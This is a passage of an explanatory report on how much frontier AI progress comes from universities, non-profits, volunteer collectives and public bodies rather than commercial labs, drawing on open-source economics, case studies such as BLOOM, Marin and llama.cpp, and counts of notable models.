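# How much frontier AI capability can come from outside commercial labs

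## What counts as a contribution from outside commercial labs?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build almost all of them. Universities, non-profit institutes, volunteer collectives and public bodies also do AI research, and they have supplied methods, datasets, software and some complete models.

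How much these actors contribute matters for governance as well as for credit. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, treats control of computing resources as a central way to govern AI. One form of control is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, such as reporting the training run. Another is a compute cap, a proposed limit on the operations or hardware an actor may use. Such rules work less well the more progress comes from people with little hardware, such as a professor with eight chips.

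### How developers make a model

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, which are called weights or parameters. Developers first gather and clean a huge collection of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the first and largest training phase, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

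Pre-training gives a base model broad knowledge, but the model is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. Bengio and colleagues class post-training as moderately demanding in compute and very demanding in labour, which should suit outsiders better than pre-training does. That may not last, since companies are putting more and more compute into reinforcement learning. Developers can also give a model some of the same skills cheaply through distillation, which means training it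 on the outputs of a stronger model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Barnett's comparisons imply roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for frontier models in 2025. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites an estimate that this compute falls about threefold each year. The newer *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives higher estimates that are broadly consistent with earlier work. At threefold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP takes about 10^24 two years later, so an outsider on a fixed budget keeps reaching capabilities that were once at the frontier. But companies apply the same methods with far more hardware, and the frontier advances too.

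People use "frontier" in two ways. The research group Epoch AI reserves the label for models whose training compute ranked in the top ten at release (documentation for *Data on AI Models*, 2025). That definition measures an input and excludes nearly every university. The other definition is based on capability. It sets the frontier at the level of the best models, however they were made, which leaves open whether anyone outside commercial labs can reach it. In late 2026, the best models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They hold the top two places in the testing firm Artificial Analysis' ranking, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the same pair at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

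### Who is an outsider

A commercial lab is a company that develops AI models for profit, whether or not it lets others download them. A non-commercial actor, or outsider for short, develops AI without seeking profit. There are four kinds of outsider.

Universities are the most familiar outside contributors. In 2015 researchers at the University of Edinburgh adapted byte-pair encoding, a way of cutting text into reusable fragments, for neural networks that translate. Barnett lists it among the techniques used in two company models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Non-profit institutes employ permanent staff and work much like small labs; the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, for example, trains the OLMo family of models. Volunteer collectives rely on peer production, in which many people choose to contribute and coordinate without a firm's orders or market prices. The usual example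 is BLOOM, a 2022 model that Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) describes as a large-scale, community-driven training run. Public bodies own supercomputers and sometimes train models on them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with the example of a Swiss public consortium that did this and released the weights, data and training code.

The kinds overlap. BLOOM's volunteers trained on a French public supercomputer, and a company, Hugging Face, convened them.

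### Open weights and the profit test

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are Chinese companies that publish the weights of leading models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose makers provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into fragments), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. With a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, users send and receive text through an interface but can't see how the model produces its output.

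Anyone with the hardware can run and modify an open-weight model, but most makers withhold the pre-training data, training pipeline and settings needed to rebuild it, as *Instella* (2025) points out. A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that others can rebuild it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 against the standard definition of open source, and none included the data recipe that the definition requires. Some licences also add conditions. Moonshot, for example, requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to its Kimi K3 model once revenue passes $20 million. Lambert does not accept licences of that kind as open source.

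Whether a model is open is separate from whether its developer is for-profit. Hugging Face, for example, is a company that releases fully open models under the name SmolLM. But many people call every downloadable model "open source", which makes it easy to assume that all such models come from "outside the big labs". Whether to count companies' downloadable models as outside contributions affects the answer more than any other choice of definition.

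In the ranking that Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. If open-weight models count as outside work, outsiders built half of the top eight. Under the profit test they almost certainly built none, since every model on Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases since 2023 came from a company. The timeline includes OpenAI's gpt-oss, so counting open-weight models as outside work would make OpenAI both a commercial lab and an outsider.

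The number of ideas credited to outsiders also depends on who counts as one. Barnett traced 36 pre-training techniques in the Llama and DeepSeek models and classified 7 of them as academic. DeepSeek developed another 5, so counting it as an outsider raises the total from 7 to 12. If DeepSeek counts because it published its models' weights, Meta's own techniques should count too, because Meta published Llama's weights.

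Access is a decent argument for grouping open-weight companies with outsiders, but it concerns only what outsiders can use. A university can build on DeepSeek's weights without asking anyone, and the capability lag (the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in another class of models) is short. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months for open-weight models. But outsiders did not make these models, and they would have no newer ones to build on if the companies stopped publishing.

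### Start-ups with volunteers, professors with company chips

Some start-ups coordinate machines that belong to other people. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 by decentralised training, which means training one model on computers in many places, under different owners, connected over the internet. The firm seeks profit, so the model is a commercial one. But a volunteer collective could use the same method, so such runs are evidence about what volunteers might achieve in future, even though they don't count as volunteer contributions.

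Academics who work with companies are harder to classify. Epoch goes by the authors' employers and counts a model as a collaboration between industry and academia when at least 30% of the authors come from each, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it ignores hardware. Barnett codes context parallelism, a method for spreading very long inputs across many chips, as academic work. The experiments behind it used hardware about as fast as 400 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of the period. Counting only authors gives the university full credit for that work, whoever owned the machines. An author who holds posts at both a university and a company could also be counted under either one.

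It probably makes most sense to give mixed teams their own category, credit an idea to the place where its authors worked, and record separately whose computers they used. These choices hardly affect the overall totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 90% of notable models to industry, which leaves less than a tenth for universities, mixed teams and everyone else. Ownership of the computers matters more for forecasts, because a university that depends on a company's cluster can lose access to it.

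### Models, ideas and tools

An outsider can contribute a finished model, an idea that others adopt, or a shared tool or dataset. These take very different amounts of compute, so an outsider that can't train a frontier model can still supply a part that every frontier model uses. The Edinburgh experiments on byte-pair encoding, for example, took about 9 × 10^18 FLOP by Barnett's estimate, on hardware less than a fortieth as fast as one H100. That is around a millionth of the training compute of a 2025 frontier model, even at the low end of the range.

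Tools and datasets are easy to overlook because they rarely appear in rankings. Common Crawl, a non-profit, archives the web and gives the archive away, and developers have used it heavily as a source of training text. Some models are also mainly tools. In 2023 EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer collective, released Pythia, a suite of models in graded sizes, so that researchers could study how behaviour changes with scale. Pythia was never meant to compete with the best models of its year, and it would look like a failure if judged against them.

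Nobody has a common unit for comparing datasets, techniques and models, so a single percentage for "the outside share of AI progress" means little unless readers know what it measures.

### Three meanings of "share"

Even for one kind of contribution, "share" can mean three things. Priority means who made the advance first. Counterfactual effect means how much later it would have come without outsiders. Potential means what outsiders could do in future with the money and hardware they can expect to have. FlashAttention, a technique from a team mostly at Stanford University, shows how widely these three measures can differ.

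Attention is the step in which a model compares every piece of its input with every other piece. For an input of N pieces, this produces a table of N × N scores. Standard software writes the table to the chip's large, slow memory and reads it back, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) instead processes the table in blocks that fit in the chip's much smaller, faster memory. Softmax, the function that turns each row of scores into proportions that sum to one, seems to need the whole row at once. The method computes the exact result block by block by keeping a running maximum and a running total for each row and rescaling earlier results as new blocks arrive.

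During training, the method also recomputes some values instead of storing them. In a test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this raised the number of arithmetic operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives a smaller typical speed-up of two to three times. Meta used the method in its Llama models.

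Judged by who published first, FlashAttention is an academic advance, and Barnett codes it as one. The credit is a little unclear, though, because Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google published a way to compute exact attention without storing the full table in December 2021, five and a half months before FlashAttention. Barnett also lists their paper among the Llama techniques, as industry work. Roughly, the company researchers were the first to save the memory, and the academics were the first to get the large gain in speed.

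Nobody can directly measure how much later the method would have appeared without the university group, but a delay of months looks more likely than one of many years. Google researchers already had part of the idea. Dao and colleagues describe their two main ingredients, working in blocks and recomputing values, as well established, and every company that trained large models stood to save money. But much richer organisations had had access to those ingredients for some time, and it was a university group that combined them, so a guess of a year would be reasonable.

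A good university group could run the FlashAttention experiments, which needed hardware equal to about eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip. But Barnett finds that the amount of hardware used to develop new techniques has grown by a factor of 2.14 each year. If that continues to 2028, the median technique will need around 1,000 H100s, about 400 times the capacity used for FlashAttention and more than most universities could provide. The barrier may be lower than this trend suggests, because researchers used that much hardware when compute was plentiful. Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, they would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

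## What does the economics of open source predict for AI?

Open-source software is the best-known case of outsiders keeping up with companies. Anyone can read, change and share its source code. Apache, a program that delivers web pages, grew out of code that an undergraduate wrote at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks* (von Hippel, 2002) reports that by 2002 Apache ran some 60% of the world's websites, despite competition from Microsoft and Netscape. That paper and two others from the same year explain why people contribute to open-source projects and under what conditions the projects succeed. Some parts of AI development meet those conditions well, but training a frontier model does not.

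### Why people write software without pay or orders

In the 1930s, the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms exist because managing work inside a company sometimes costs less than trading on markets. But most contributors to open-source projects follow neither a price nor a boss. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, Benkler (2002), a law professor, described peer production as a third way to organise work, with an advantage where human creativity is the scarce input. A manager can't easily tell who would be good at which creative task, whereas people know more about their own talents, and an open project lets them look through far more tasks than one employer could offer.

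A small task needs only a small motive, so motivation is less of a problem than it seems. In the Mars Clickworkers project, tens of thousands of people mapped craters in five-minute stints. Benkler writes the general case as C_m > V > C_sp, where V is the value of a contribution, C_m is the cost of obtaining it with money, and C_sp is the cost of obtaining it through enjoyment and recognition. Contributions in this range are worth obtaining socially but would cost more than they are worth if bought. Payment can even reduce participation if it spoils the social reward.

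Benkler sets three conditions for an open collaborative project to succeed. The work must be modular, so that people can produce its parts independently and at different times. Most parts must be small, though a mix of sizes helps because keen contributors can take on more. Finally, it must take little effort to combine the parts and to catch incompetent or malicious contributions. The total amount of work is not a condition, so a job that takes thousands of hours is manageable if 15,000 people share it. A novel is a poor candidate because separately written fragments rarely make a good one.

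Benkler also expects peer production to do best where equipment is cheap and widespread, so that creativity is the main thing in short supply. This premise matters a great deal for AI. For more than 150 years, printing presses, film and broadcasting cost so much that their owners organised most cultural production, until cheap personal computers changed this.

*Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) explains contributions mostly through self-interest. A programmer takes part if the immediate and later benefits outweigh what she gives up, chiefly time she could have spent on something else. The later benefits include job offers, access to investors and the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole group these as a signalling incentive, which is strongest when the right people see the work and can judge the author's talent from it. Open code strengthens this incentive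 because anyone can check who wrote what and how hard it was. The signalling incentive also leads volunteers to prefer building tools for other programmers over designing friendly interfaces or providing technical support.

A small share of contributors writes most open source code. Lerner and Tirole cite an analysis of 3,149 projects with nearly 13,000 contributors, in which the most active tenth wrote 72% of the code and over three-quarters made only one contribution.

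Von Hippel argues that users innovate because they need the result. In 1978 the Hawaiian windsurfer Larry Stanley put foot straps on a board because riders kept flying off in mid-air. Apache's early developers ran websites and were fixing their own problems. Users often know things about their needs that they'd struggle to explain to a manufacturer. Networks of users can manage without manufacturers if some of them gain enough to innovate, some are willing to share, and the innovation can spread cheaply enough to compete with commercial products. If it can't spread that cheaply, von Hippel expects users to invent and test things that companies then manufacture.

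How much users invent varies widely by field. In the studies von Hippel collected, users developed all seven first-of-their-kind machines for making semiconductors and electronic parts, but none of the six engineering polymers or sixteen plastic additives.

### What the code is worth

In a 2024 working paper, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School estimated the value of open-source code. According to the news site The Decoder, they used a census of the open code inside companies' products and a dataset of the code on companies' websites. They estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion (the supply-side value), and that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses a package had to write its own copy (the demand-side value).

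The larger figure, $8.8 trillion, comes from multiplying the cost of each package by the estimated number of companies using it, as Whitacre (2024) explains in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*. The ratio between the two figures, about 2,100, therefore measures reuse. Whitacre, who worked at the software company Sentry at the time, rejects the larger figure. He argues that without open source, companies would buy most of these programs from whichever firm stepped in to write them. An appendix to the working paper prices that scenario at $177 million. This looks too low, since it wouldn't cover the cost of writing the code once, but Whitacre is right that companies would never spend $8.8 trillion. The estimates are also based on lines of code, which leave out maintenance and non-technical labour, as *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024)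 notes.

The smaller figure, $4.15 billion, is more useful for judging what outsiders could build because it measures the cost of production. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading AI system at hundreds of millions of dollars, so $4.15 billion would pay for roughly five to twenty of them. People working in the open, many of them on company salaries, have therefore already produced software as expensive as several frontier models. But they produced it in small pieces over many years, and they mostly contributed time rather than money.

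### Where people collaborate on open models

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. The researchers started from 250 heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face, all adapted from popular base models, then picked projects of different kinds and from different regions. The sample includes Meta's Llama, EleutherAI, the National Library of Norway and Masakhane, a grassroots group that works on African languages. Because the researchers looked for mature and active projects, the interviews provide little evidence about attempts that failed. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, which is also in the sample.

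Linåker and colleagues found that a small, selected group usually does the work before release and that many more people join afterwards. Benkler's conditions explain much of this pattern.

| Part of AI development | Independent pieces? | Small pieces? | Cheap to combine and check? | Main input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software libraries | Yes, if the design allows it | Often | Yes | Skilled time |
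| Datasets | Yes | Yes, down to one sentence | Partly | Time and existing text |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes, down to one question | Mostly | Subject knowledge |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, on separate copies | Fairly | Results usually stay separate | Existing weights, some hardware |
| A pre-training run | No | No | No | Chips and electricity |

Software libraries come closest to the original case, but the code has to suit outside contributors. In 1998 Netscape released part of its browser's code under the name Mozilla. Outside developers posted only about two dozen contributions in the first year. Lerner and Tirole attribute much of this to the code, whose parts were so interwoven that nobody could easily work on just one. Netscape had to restructure it. They also think programmers distrusted a project under a company's control.

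A lack of expertise also limits outside contributions to AI training software. A developer at EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that outsiders seldom contribute to GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training library, because few people know enough to do so. Many organisations also build training tools around their own internal systems, which makes the tools hard to share.

The work of building a dataset is easy to divide among many people. Several projects have gathered data for neglected languages by having speakers each add or correct a few sentences. Checking and cleaning the data is harder, as is dealing with copyright. Organisations that have done this work are often reluctant to give it away, so more of them take data than contribute it. Still, a released dataset can spread quickly. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a post-training dataset called Infinity Instruct, and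 within three months other developers had used it on more than 130 models.

Evaluations, the tests that measure what models can do, are probably the part of AI best suited to open source development. One person can write a good test question, and the question stays useful whoever else contributes. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness runs many tests in a consistent way so developers can compare models. Companies benefit from shared tests too, because no developer can write tests for everything and buyers have more reason to trust a score from a test the seller didn't design.

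Fine-tuning is cheap enough for many people to try. By the time of the study, Hugging Face hosted almost two million models, many of them adaptations of others. But when a hundred people each fine-tune Llama, they usually end up with a hundred separate models, whereas programmers' improvements to Apache accumulate in one program. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of the models on Hugging Face get 99% of the downloads and that users soon move on to newer ones.

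Post-training before a model's release is surprisingly closed for work that needs so much labour. Linåker and colleagues found little open collaboration at this stage, even among projects that release their models. Teams change direction quickly and don't want competitors to see their methods. Benkler's conditions for peer production don't cover secrecy, so a stage of development can meet them and still be closed to outsiders.

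### Why pre-training is different

People can't split a pre-training run into parts and finish them separately in their spare time, because each adjustment of the weights starts from the result of the one before. Many chips can share the arithmetic, but they have to exchange results repeatedly during the run. Decentralised training is an attempt to loosen this constraint by having the machines communicate less often.

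The pieces are also too big for individual volunteers. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. One chip would need more than 300 years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the low end for frontier models in 2025. A volunteer with a gaming computer can fix a bug in a library in an evening, but can't contribute noticeably to a run of this size.

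Hardware is also harder to share than code. A programmer who gives away code still has it, and a million people can use it at once. But a chip that is busy with one run can't work on another, and somebody has to buy it and pay for its electricity. Benkler explains why people contribute their time. Enjoyment and recognition will get a volunteer to spend an evening on a project, but they won't get her ten thousand chips unless her work impresses someone who owns them. In this respect, pre-training looks more like the age of printing presses and broadcasters than the age of the home computer.

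Mistakes in pre-training are expensive too. In open-source software, maintainers can reject a volunteer's bad code or go back to the previous version. Large peer-production projects can also absorb duplicate work, and Benkler describes how some of them use it to average out bad contributions. Repeating a pre-training run doubles the cost. A team can restart from a saved copy of the model, but if it discovers after two months that the data was faulty from the start, it has lost two months of computing. Whoever supplies the chips will therefore want people they trust to make the important decisions in advance.

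In interviews, developers told Linåker and colleagues that pre-training takes so much planning that it leaves little room for spontaneous collaboration, and that a partner who joins late can disrupt the experiments and the budget. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation that invites the public to help with its models, leaves the training mostly to an internal team because few people in Poland have the expertise.

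Individual credit is also harder to earn in AI, because nobody can identify one person's share of a model's weights the way anyone can see which lines of Apache a programmer wrote. Lerner and Tirole's signalling incentive still applies to the data and code around a training run, and to scientific papers about it.

A large open project could still include a central training run. Benkler accepts that a project may need some hierarchy to combine contributions. But the people in charge of the run need a budget, and having more volunteers does little to provide one.

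### BigScience, EleutherAI and Marin

BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, used peer production for the modular work and a single public supercomputer for the training run, which couldn't be split. The project drew over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations, according to Linåker and colleagues. Besides the model, they produced a large open dataset called ROOTS. The operators of the French supercomputer, Jean Zay, invited the project to use it, with support from the government.

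BLOOM, released in 2022, had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 and a third as many as PaLM, which Google had announced a few months earlier. In English it generally did no better than GPT-3, though it covered dozens of other languages. A thousand contributors and a national supercomputer therefore got to within roughly two years of the frontier. That is impressive for a first attempt, but the number of contributors probably had little to do with it, since ten times as many people using the same machine wouldn't have produced a much larger model.

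EleutherAI has relied on companies for its largest runs. The cloud firm CoreWeave supplied the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model with about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, and the start-up Stability AI supplied the chips for Pythia. Neither model was close to the frontier. EleutherAI's software has arguably mattered more than its models, because the Evaluation Harness stays useful as models change, while a model from 2022 is now mainly of historical interest.

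Marin, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, opens up the research process further. Its members plan and review experiments in public on the software platform GitHub, much as programmers review each other's code. This makes model design more modular, because an outsider can propose a small experiment without running the final training job. Google provides the chips through a programme for researchers. Marin's first model, in 2025, had 8 billion parameters and did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which was then almost a year old. Llama 3.1 8B was far below the frontier, so Marin had shown only that an open process can match a company at small scale.

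In all three cases people gave their time, but a government or a company supplied the hardware. Hardware owners can have their own reasons to help. Developers told Linåker and colleagues that supercomputing centres look for projects like these to test their machines under heavy load. Poland's Cyfronet centre, for example, trained SpeakLeash's Bielik models. Such arrangements can give an outsider a training run, but the owner decides its size and whether there will be another.

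### llama.cpp and the companies that joined it

Hardware was not such a problem for the software project llama.cpp, because its users already owned the computers they needed. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary computers, while Meta's own code was written for an expensive Nvidia chip. When a model generates text, a computer often spends more time fetching the weights from memory than doing arithmetic with them, so Gerganov stored each weight in as little as 4 bits. At that precision, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in a normal laptop's memory.

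Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on many tests. People could therefore run a model comparable to the 2020 frontier at home in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. llama.cpp made Meta's work usable on more machines, but the capability came from Meta's training run.

llama.cpp meets Benkler's conditions well, partly because its maintainers made it more modular. In 2024 they separated model-specific code from chip-specific code, and they later gave each type of chip its own component. A contributor could then work on one part without changing most of the rest. By March 2026 the project supported 17 kinds of hardware.

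The project also attracted companies. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied 7,681 contributions that the maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Individuals without a known corporate tie made roughly 65% of them in the early quarters and about 30% by 2026. Company employees and the project's core team made up the difference. The shares are approximate because Lee and colleagues inferred many people's employers from email addresses and online profiles, and they counted small fixes and major redesigns equally, but the change is large. In February 2026 the founding team, which maintains the project, joined the company Hugging Face.

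llama.cpp is a typical case. Writers on the digital economy once hoped that peer production would transform it, but Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, observes that firms mostly absorbed open source into their businesses instead. Much of what people call community work is therefore company work under an open licence, and a count of open-source contributions will overstate what outsiders could do alone.

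### Why firms pay for things they give away

Lerner and Tirole explain that free software can raise demand for something else a firm sells. They compare it to giving away the razor to sell more blades. Red Hat sells support for Linux, so it earns more when more people use Linux. Chip makers have a similar interest in llama.cpp, because every model that runs well on Apple's chips is a reason to buy a Mac. Roughly 800 of the contributions Lee and colleagues studied concern the code for Nvidia's chips, and about 420 concern the code for Apple's.

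Firms also save money when outsiders fix bugs and add features, and can turn some free users into paying customers, as the *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) describes. But other firms benefit from the same code without paying for it, so Lerner and Tirole expect corporate support to stay limited unless the firms that benefit share the cost.

Releasing an existing product is a bigger step than funding a shared tool, because the firm gives up what it could have earned by selling the product. Lerner and Tirole conclude that a release is profitable only if the firm gains more elsewhere than it loses in those earnings. They expect the temptation to be strongest for a firm that is too small to compete in the product's market or has fallen behind the leader.

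The same reasoning applies to model weights. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and can use better models throughout its products, so it benefits when outsiders improve Llama. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to their models. If they published the weights of their best ones, other companies could sell the same service without having paid for the training.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) finds evidence for this in data on major model releases. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model openly for every 10 points by which the model led the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to release a model openly than other for-profit developers, all else equal. These are correlations, and developers may have had other reasons to keep strong models closed, including safety. Habibi also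 finds that research activity rose after Meta released LLaMA, which supports the idea that a firm benefits from outsiders' work when it releases a model.

Habibi's theoretical model suggests that firms gain most from openness when their products cover a moderate share of the possible uses of language models. A small firm has few products that a better model would improve, so it prefers to sell access. A firm whose products covered nearly every use would already have so many resources that outside help would add little. Even the largest technology companies' products cover only a modest share of uses, which puts these companies in the middle group.

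Most of the strong Chinese open-weight releases came after Habibi's January 2025 paper, but they fit the pattern too. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and open models increase demand for it. Its models also trail the leading American ones, as do DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. If one of these companies took the lead, it would have more to gain from selling access and less reason to publish its weights.

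## How many leading models were built outside companies?

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, counts 95 notable models in 2025 on the most widely used list of important AI releases. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%) without a university or other partner. Companies and universities built five together, academia built one alone, and two are classed as "Other". If both "Other" models are non-commercial, 3 of the 95 (3.2%) were built without a company.

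Stanford took these numbers from Epoch AI's database on 12 February 2026. Our World in Data charts the same database by year and refreshed its copy on 26 November 2026, but the count for 2026 is still incomplete. Models built outside companies are probably the most likely to be missing, because Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add less prominent ones. That makes 2025 the most recent year with a usable count. Even the 2025 count may miss a few outside models, because Stanford took its copy only six weeks after the year ended.

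The exact totals are uncertain. Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter lists 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025, while the full chapter lists 50 and 30. One extra model would double the universities' share. But the companies' share would fall below 80% only if the list were missing at least 14 models built outside companies, so the main result looks safe.

### How companies took over

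Companies' dominance is fairly recent. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in a 2023 paper in *Science* that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They measured size by the number of parameters, according to Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

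Thompson contrasts this with drug research, which universities and companies share about equally. A university can identify a drug target at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to a company. He doesn't see as natural a division of labour in AI, because developers can't easily break a large model into modules. Pre-training fails Benkler's test for peer production for the same reason.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), measured size by training compute instead. From 650 notable models, they picked those in the top quarter by compute for their period. Academic labs built around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The share built by industry alone reached around 81% in 2022. Joint academic-industry teams have built about 20% since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s. Besiroglu and colleagues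 think these partnerships may have helped companies take over, since some academics used them as a route into industry jobs.

The 96% and 81% figures are compatible because they cover different years, and one study ranked models by parameters while the other ranked them by compute. The share also depends on how a study classifies joint work. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022. Companies alone built 16 of them (70%), universities alone built only one, and the other six were joint projects or came from other kinds of organisation.

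The outside models were also much smaller. ProtT5-XXL, a protein model, was the largest academic-led model in the study that learned from unlabelled data, as language models do. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, but they used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model.

Besiroglu and colleagues also found some evidence that compute caused the shift. They looked at about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Where terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in abstracts, the share of papers from academic-only teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modelling. This fits the evidence on model size, but it is only a correlation, and a subfield that becomes profitable would attract both companies and hardware.

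### How a model becomes "notable"

Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a recognised benchmark or a task of real interest
- historical significance on a similar level
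- a judgement by staff that it is as notable as the others

Company models qualify for the list almost as soon as they come out because of their cost and user numbers. If the most expensive run so far cost $300 million, for example, the threshold for the cost test is $3 million, which a large lab can easily afford. A typical university model has to qualify through citations, a benchmark record or the staff's judgement. Citations take years to build up, so a good academic model from 2025 may not reach 5,000 until 2028 or later. The rules could therefore account for some of the recent fall in the academic share. Besiroglu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing a paper's citations with those of other papers from the same period and having no test for cost or users, and they still found a steep fall.

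The selection criteria have also changed or differ between pages. The citation threshold is 1,000 on Epoch AI's main data page but 5,000 in its documentation. According to an earlier description in Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025), the selection of models from 2020 onwards is partly subjective because the importance of new work is harder to judge.

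The count also favours companies that release models often. Epoch's staff usually list the version of a model that used the most compute, but they can add other versions that are notable in their own right. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 notable models in 2025 and Ai2 with one, though Ai2 released at least two flagship language models that year. Outsiders have a much larger share if we count organisations instead of models. Stanford's chart for 2025 includes fifteen companies, four academic institutions and Ai2, so outsiders make up a quarter of the twenty organisations.

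That quarter overstates outsiders' role at least as much as the count of models understates it, since several of the academic institutions probably made the list by working with companies. But it helps explain why people who follow the field can disagree about how much outsiders do. Many outside groups produce something notable, even though a few companies produce most of the models on the list.

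### Who gets credit for joint work

Under Epoch AI's 30% rule for joint work, a model with a quarter of its authors at universities counts as industry. Notes from the AI Index's 2025 edition, quoted in a slide deck by the investment firm BOND, instead limit "industry" to models made only by companies and put models from government agencies under "academia".

A change in the listed affiliations could move a series of models from the joint category to the industry one, even if the same people did the work. In its table of model scores, for example, Epoch AI lists GLM-4.6, from September 2025, under both the Chinese company Z.ai and Tsinghua University. It lists GLM-4.7, released less than three months later, under Z.ai alone.

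Volunteer projects can also be hidden in the data. The same table credits BLOOM to Hugging Face, a company, and BigScience, a research collective. Our World in Data puts any combination of organisation types with fewer than 20 notable models under "Other", so BLOOM, the best-known volunteer model, is probably counted there.

The outside share for 2025 depends on how joint work is counted, as shown below. The percentages are calculated from Stanford's counts, assuming that both "Other" models are non-commercial.

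| What counts as outside work | Models | Share of 95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academia alone | 1 | 1.1% |
| Academia and "Other" | 3 | 3.2% |
| The same, plus half credit for joint models | 5.5 | 5.8% |
| The same, plus full credit for joint models | 8 | 8.4% |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest, but all of them are small. The choice of how to count joint work made a bigger practical difference a few years ago. Universities built about 10% of the compute-intensive models of the early 2020s on their own, and their share rises to about 30% if they get full credit for joint work.

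### The best outside models against the frontier

A notable model can be far less capable than the best models of its time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In Epoch AI's table, the leaders by June 2026 were GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, and newer models have since passed them.

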